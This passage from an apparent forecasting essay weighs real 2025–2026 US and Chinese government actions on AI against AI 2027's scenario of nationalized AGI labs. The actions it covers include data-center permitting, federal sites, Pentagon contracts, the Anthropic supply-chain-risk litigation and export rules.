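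This resembles a pooled national project, but it mostly pools the government's own computers and data. Companies can take part through agreements, and the department may use cloud computing, but nobody has to hand over chips. Some of the research might eventually help AI, because semiconductors are among the priority fields, but that would be a slower route to AGI than a larger training run next year.

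Trump writes that the mission will achieve "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but he doesn't estimate the speedup or compare it with what companies would do anyway. The order also provides no money, and most of the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

### Faster permits

The most direct attempt to remove delays is a July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A data center qualifies for faster federal permitting if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Power lines, gas turbines, transformers and chip factories can also qualify, so the order covers several construction bottlenecks.

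Under the order, agencies look for types of construction to exempt from detailed environmental review. They also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself make such a review necessary. Officials are to hold one endangered species consultation on ten years of common construction work instead of one for each site. Each of these steps could save months for a project waiting for a federal decision.

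Trump doesn't estimate the total time saved, which probably varies a great deal. A data center on private land may need few federal permits, and most of its delays come from utilities, local authorities or equipment suppliers. The time savings Aschenbrenner expects from permit reform apply best to large power plants and transmission lines.

The order also directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Purchase promises would be the kind of public money most likely to add capacity if private investors retreated. But the order specifies no amount, and the support again depends on appropriations.

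The White House's AI Action Plan, from the same month, combined these efforts with research and diplomacy. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee describes its aims as faster innovation, American infrastructure and international leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan also recommends that the Pentagon arrange priority access to cloud companies' computing power in a national emergency. That would give the government a legal way to gather private compute quickly, although the stated purpose is to fight a war, not to build AGI.

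### Data centers on federal land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites that could hold AI data centers, and in July it chose four to offer to developers. It later added a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which is now by far the largest project.

| Site | Planned data center | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | SoftBank's energy company, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas plants | Construction due to start in 2026 |
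| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Private investors, more than $100 billion | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | A private developer | Lease negotiations |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None for now | | Proposals turned down |

The first three would have a combined 12.8 GW. At the 550 watts per H100e that AI 2027 assumes for chips made in 2027, that much power could run about 23 million H100e, close to the 27 million in Berg and Ho's national project. But the government will own none of these chips, and it has announced no plan to use the sites together for one training run.

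According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the Japanese money pays for 9.2 GW of gas power at Portsmouth, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Berg and Ho assumed roughly $1.1 billion. At the Portsmouth price, the power plants for their 7.4 GW site would cost $27 billion instead of $8 billion, which is still little compared with the cost of the chips. The money comes from a trade agreement, so the US government's main financial contribution here was to negotiate for Japan's funds.

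Whether federal land saves time is harder to judge. Paducah already has transmission lines, water and fiber connections, which a developer elsewhere might wait years for. But the department chose the site in July 2025, asked for offers in November and announced its partners only in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Selecting the partners took about a year, most of the time it took to build the first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the agreement to supply power.

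The 2031 completion date is later than Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence and more than three years later than the date in either ending of AI 2027. Parts of the campus may well open earlier, but a site that the government selected in 2025 can't contribute much to reaching a milestone in 2027.

Savannah River is less advanced. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes a plan to start with gas and move to nuclear power. The agency has only chosen Amentum to negotiate with, and the lease still needs several federal approvals.

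The government enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs at Oak Ridge, and in 2025 an Energy Department official connected the site with a "Manhattan Project 2.0" for AI. The department offered two parcels there, one of which included part of the old uranium complex. Companies submitted proposals by December 2025, but *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reported in August 2026 that the department was turning them down for now so it could finish the leases in Ohio and Kentucky.

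The department gave no other reason. Its explanation suggests that even handing out land can strain an agency's staff, which makes it seem less likely that the department could merge several AI companies quickly. Local opposition could also be an obstacle. The two counties around Oak Ridge were introducing two-year bans on new data centers, although these don't apply inside the city.

### Small contracts and a share in Intel

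Also in July 2025, the Pentagon made its first large agreements with the AI laboratories. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling. Even the full $800 million is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital projects every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

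The contracts pay the laboratories for military uses of AI, such as agents that carry out staff work, rather than for training better models. If anything, serving the Pentagon takes chips away from research, though too few to matter.

The Pentagon's contracts with four rival companies also differ from AI 2027, in which the government contracts only with OpenBrain. In a draft memo from spring 2026, the White House likewise tells agencies to use multiple AI providers, according to Transformer. This policy keeps the government from depending on one company. A consolidation would create that dependence, so officials would have to reverse their procurement policy as well as overcome the companies' resistance.

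Among these measures, the largest sum of appropriated money went to the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the company announced that the federal government would acquire 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Grants that Intel had already won under the 2022 CHIPS Act supplied $5.7 billion, and a program to make secure chips for the military supplied the other $3.2 billion. The government received the shares for money it had already promised, so the deal added hardly any new funding.

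Intel is one of the few companies that might eventually make advanced AI chips in large numbers in the United States, so supporting it could reduce dependence on TSMC. For the next few years, though, TSMC's factories and packaging lines will limit supply. The stake makes the government a part-owner of a chip supplier, without a board seat, which is far from controlling an AI laboratory.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

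The US government used legal pressure against an AI company in early 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such terms, and the company refused.

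The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let it demand Claude on its own terms. Instead, it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which means the military stops using Claude. A government that considered a model indispensable for a race with China would presumably have tried harder to keep it.

On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). If the Pentagon had enforced this order literally, it could have badly delayed Anthropic's research, because Anthropic trains and runs its models on other companies' hardware, including chips from Google, a Pentagon contractor. Suppliers might have had to choose between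 Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The restriction that took effect was much narrower. MeriTalk reported after an April court ruling that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for anything else. Other agencies could keep working with Anthropic while the lawsuits continued.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results differed because the government had relied on two statutes. In late March, about a month after the announcement, a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider government ban. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's label, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. In August the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic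 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed about three weeks earlier. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

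In AI 2027, the American government closes five rival AGI projects and transfers their chips within about a month, and none of the companies sues. In reality, one company got a court to block a much milder measure in about a month. Another court left the Pentagon's label in force throughout, so a lawsuit might not stop a takeover. But a government planning a takeover could easily spend half a year in court without knowing whether it would win.

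There is little sign that the dispute slowed Anthropic's research. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the estimate covers the months of the dispute. The military probably lost more time, since it had to replace a supplier. For a forecast of AGI, the case is therefore better evidence of how hard a merger would be than of how much a hostile government can slow a laboratory.

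The Pentagon also found other suppliers. Google agreed in spring 2026 to let it use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. Competition between laboratories gave the government most of what it wanted from Anthropic without a takeover. Merging the laboratories would end that competition and leave the government with a single supplier, which could refuse its terms.

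### Informal control and talk of nationalization

Transformer, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 to stop expanding access to Claude Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Officials apparently feared that the model could get into the wrong hands. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both more customers and the government.

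The White House had no specific legal power to block the model, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". This resembles the early stages of soft nationalization, because a company already on bad terms with the government had reason to cooperate. But it falls well short of government control over research, and no officials joined Anthropic's management, whereas in AI 2027 they join OpenBrain's in October 2027.

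Limiting access to a model slows its spread without slowing work on the next one. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February. With fewer customers to serve, the company might have had more chips for research, although the White House wanted some of that capacity for government use. The request may be the closest an American official has come to telling an AI lab how to divide its compute.

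The White House, meanwhile, was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's label. Two U.S. representatives introduced a bill to give a firmer legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models with the companies' cooperation. These voluntary tests would probably do little to slow research.

Public discussion of outright nationalization has grown too. In spring 2026, The Atlantic published an article imagining what would happen if the United States nationalized its AI companies. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about private chief executives. Neither argument depends on nationalization bringing AGI sooner.

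### Requests for a slower pace

In the second half of 2026, the people building advanced AI increasingly asked the government to help slow it down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

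Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models came before superintelligence, the waits would add six to nine months, at least three times the two months that AI 2027's consolidation might save, according to the more generous of the informal polls. Amodei opposes a general pause and means only to lengthen the last stage of development.

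At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The length of any delay would depend on where the companies set the limits and how long they took to show that their safeguards worked.

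Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also need protection from antitrust law. The government could waive the rules for them at almost no cost, as it did to speed up wartime penicillin production.

The administration has shown little interest so far. Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them. In AI 2027 the President also rejects requests to slow OpenBrain, but those requests come from companies that have fallen behind and would benefit. The real requests come partly from leading companies, so self-interest is a weaker explanation, though rules that are expensive to follow can still keep smaller rivals out.

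If Congress adopted Amodei's proposals, state involvement would delay the most powerful models by design. A forecaster who adjusts a timeline for the proposals should also estimate how likely they are to become law.

### China's separate laboratories

AI 2027's boldest prediction about government action is that Chinese laboratories will already be sharing trained models by the end of 2026. But the public record shows DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies still developing and releasing their own models. After DeepSeek released its V4 models in the spring, Transformer reported that Chinese AI companies were driving demand for a new Huawei chip and that Huawei was struggling to make enough. In the scenario, a central authority would have allocated those chips.

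Some cooperation could be secret. AI 2027's merger begins with companies sharing ideas, which outsiders might not notice for months. The later stages, when most new chips go to a single site, would be harder to hide.

The Chinese state is still heavily involved in the industry. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described "massive subsidies" for priority industries, including chips and AI. In spring 2026, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Subsidies could add compute if Chinese factories can make more chips. Blocking a foreign purchase keeps a company and its staff from coming under American control, but doesn't merge the company with another one.

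The planning agency's latest announcement is also some evidence against a crash program. On November 3, 2026, the agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such rules could slow AI development somewhat, depending on how strictly officials apply them. But a state can write safety rules and race at the same time, so the announcement doesn't show that China has decided against a national project.

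American policy may have affected the pace of Chinese research more than Chinese policy has. Chinese companies had been avoiding the ban on importing Nvidia chips by using them in overseas data centers. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

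The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release brings about the same progress, the company would be working at half its previous pace. Using the exponents on compute in METR's simple timelines model, that slowdown would correspond to losing roughly 54% to 75% of its compute. A loss of that size is plausible for a company that relies heavily on rented foreign chips, but it would be a poor guide to the effect on Chinese laboratories with more chips at home. Moonshot could also recover some of the lost time by buying chips from Huawei.

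Even a six-month delay to each Chinese release would lengthen the American lead but would not bring any American milestone forward. The overseas data centers might rent the chips to American laboratories instead, which would give those laboratories slightly more compute. That would happen only if the laboratories wanted capacity in those places and could pay at least as much as the Chinese customers had.
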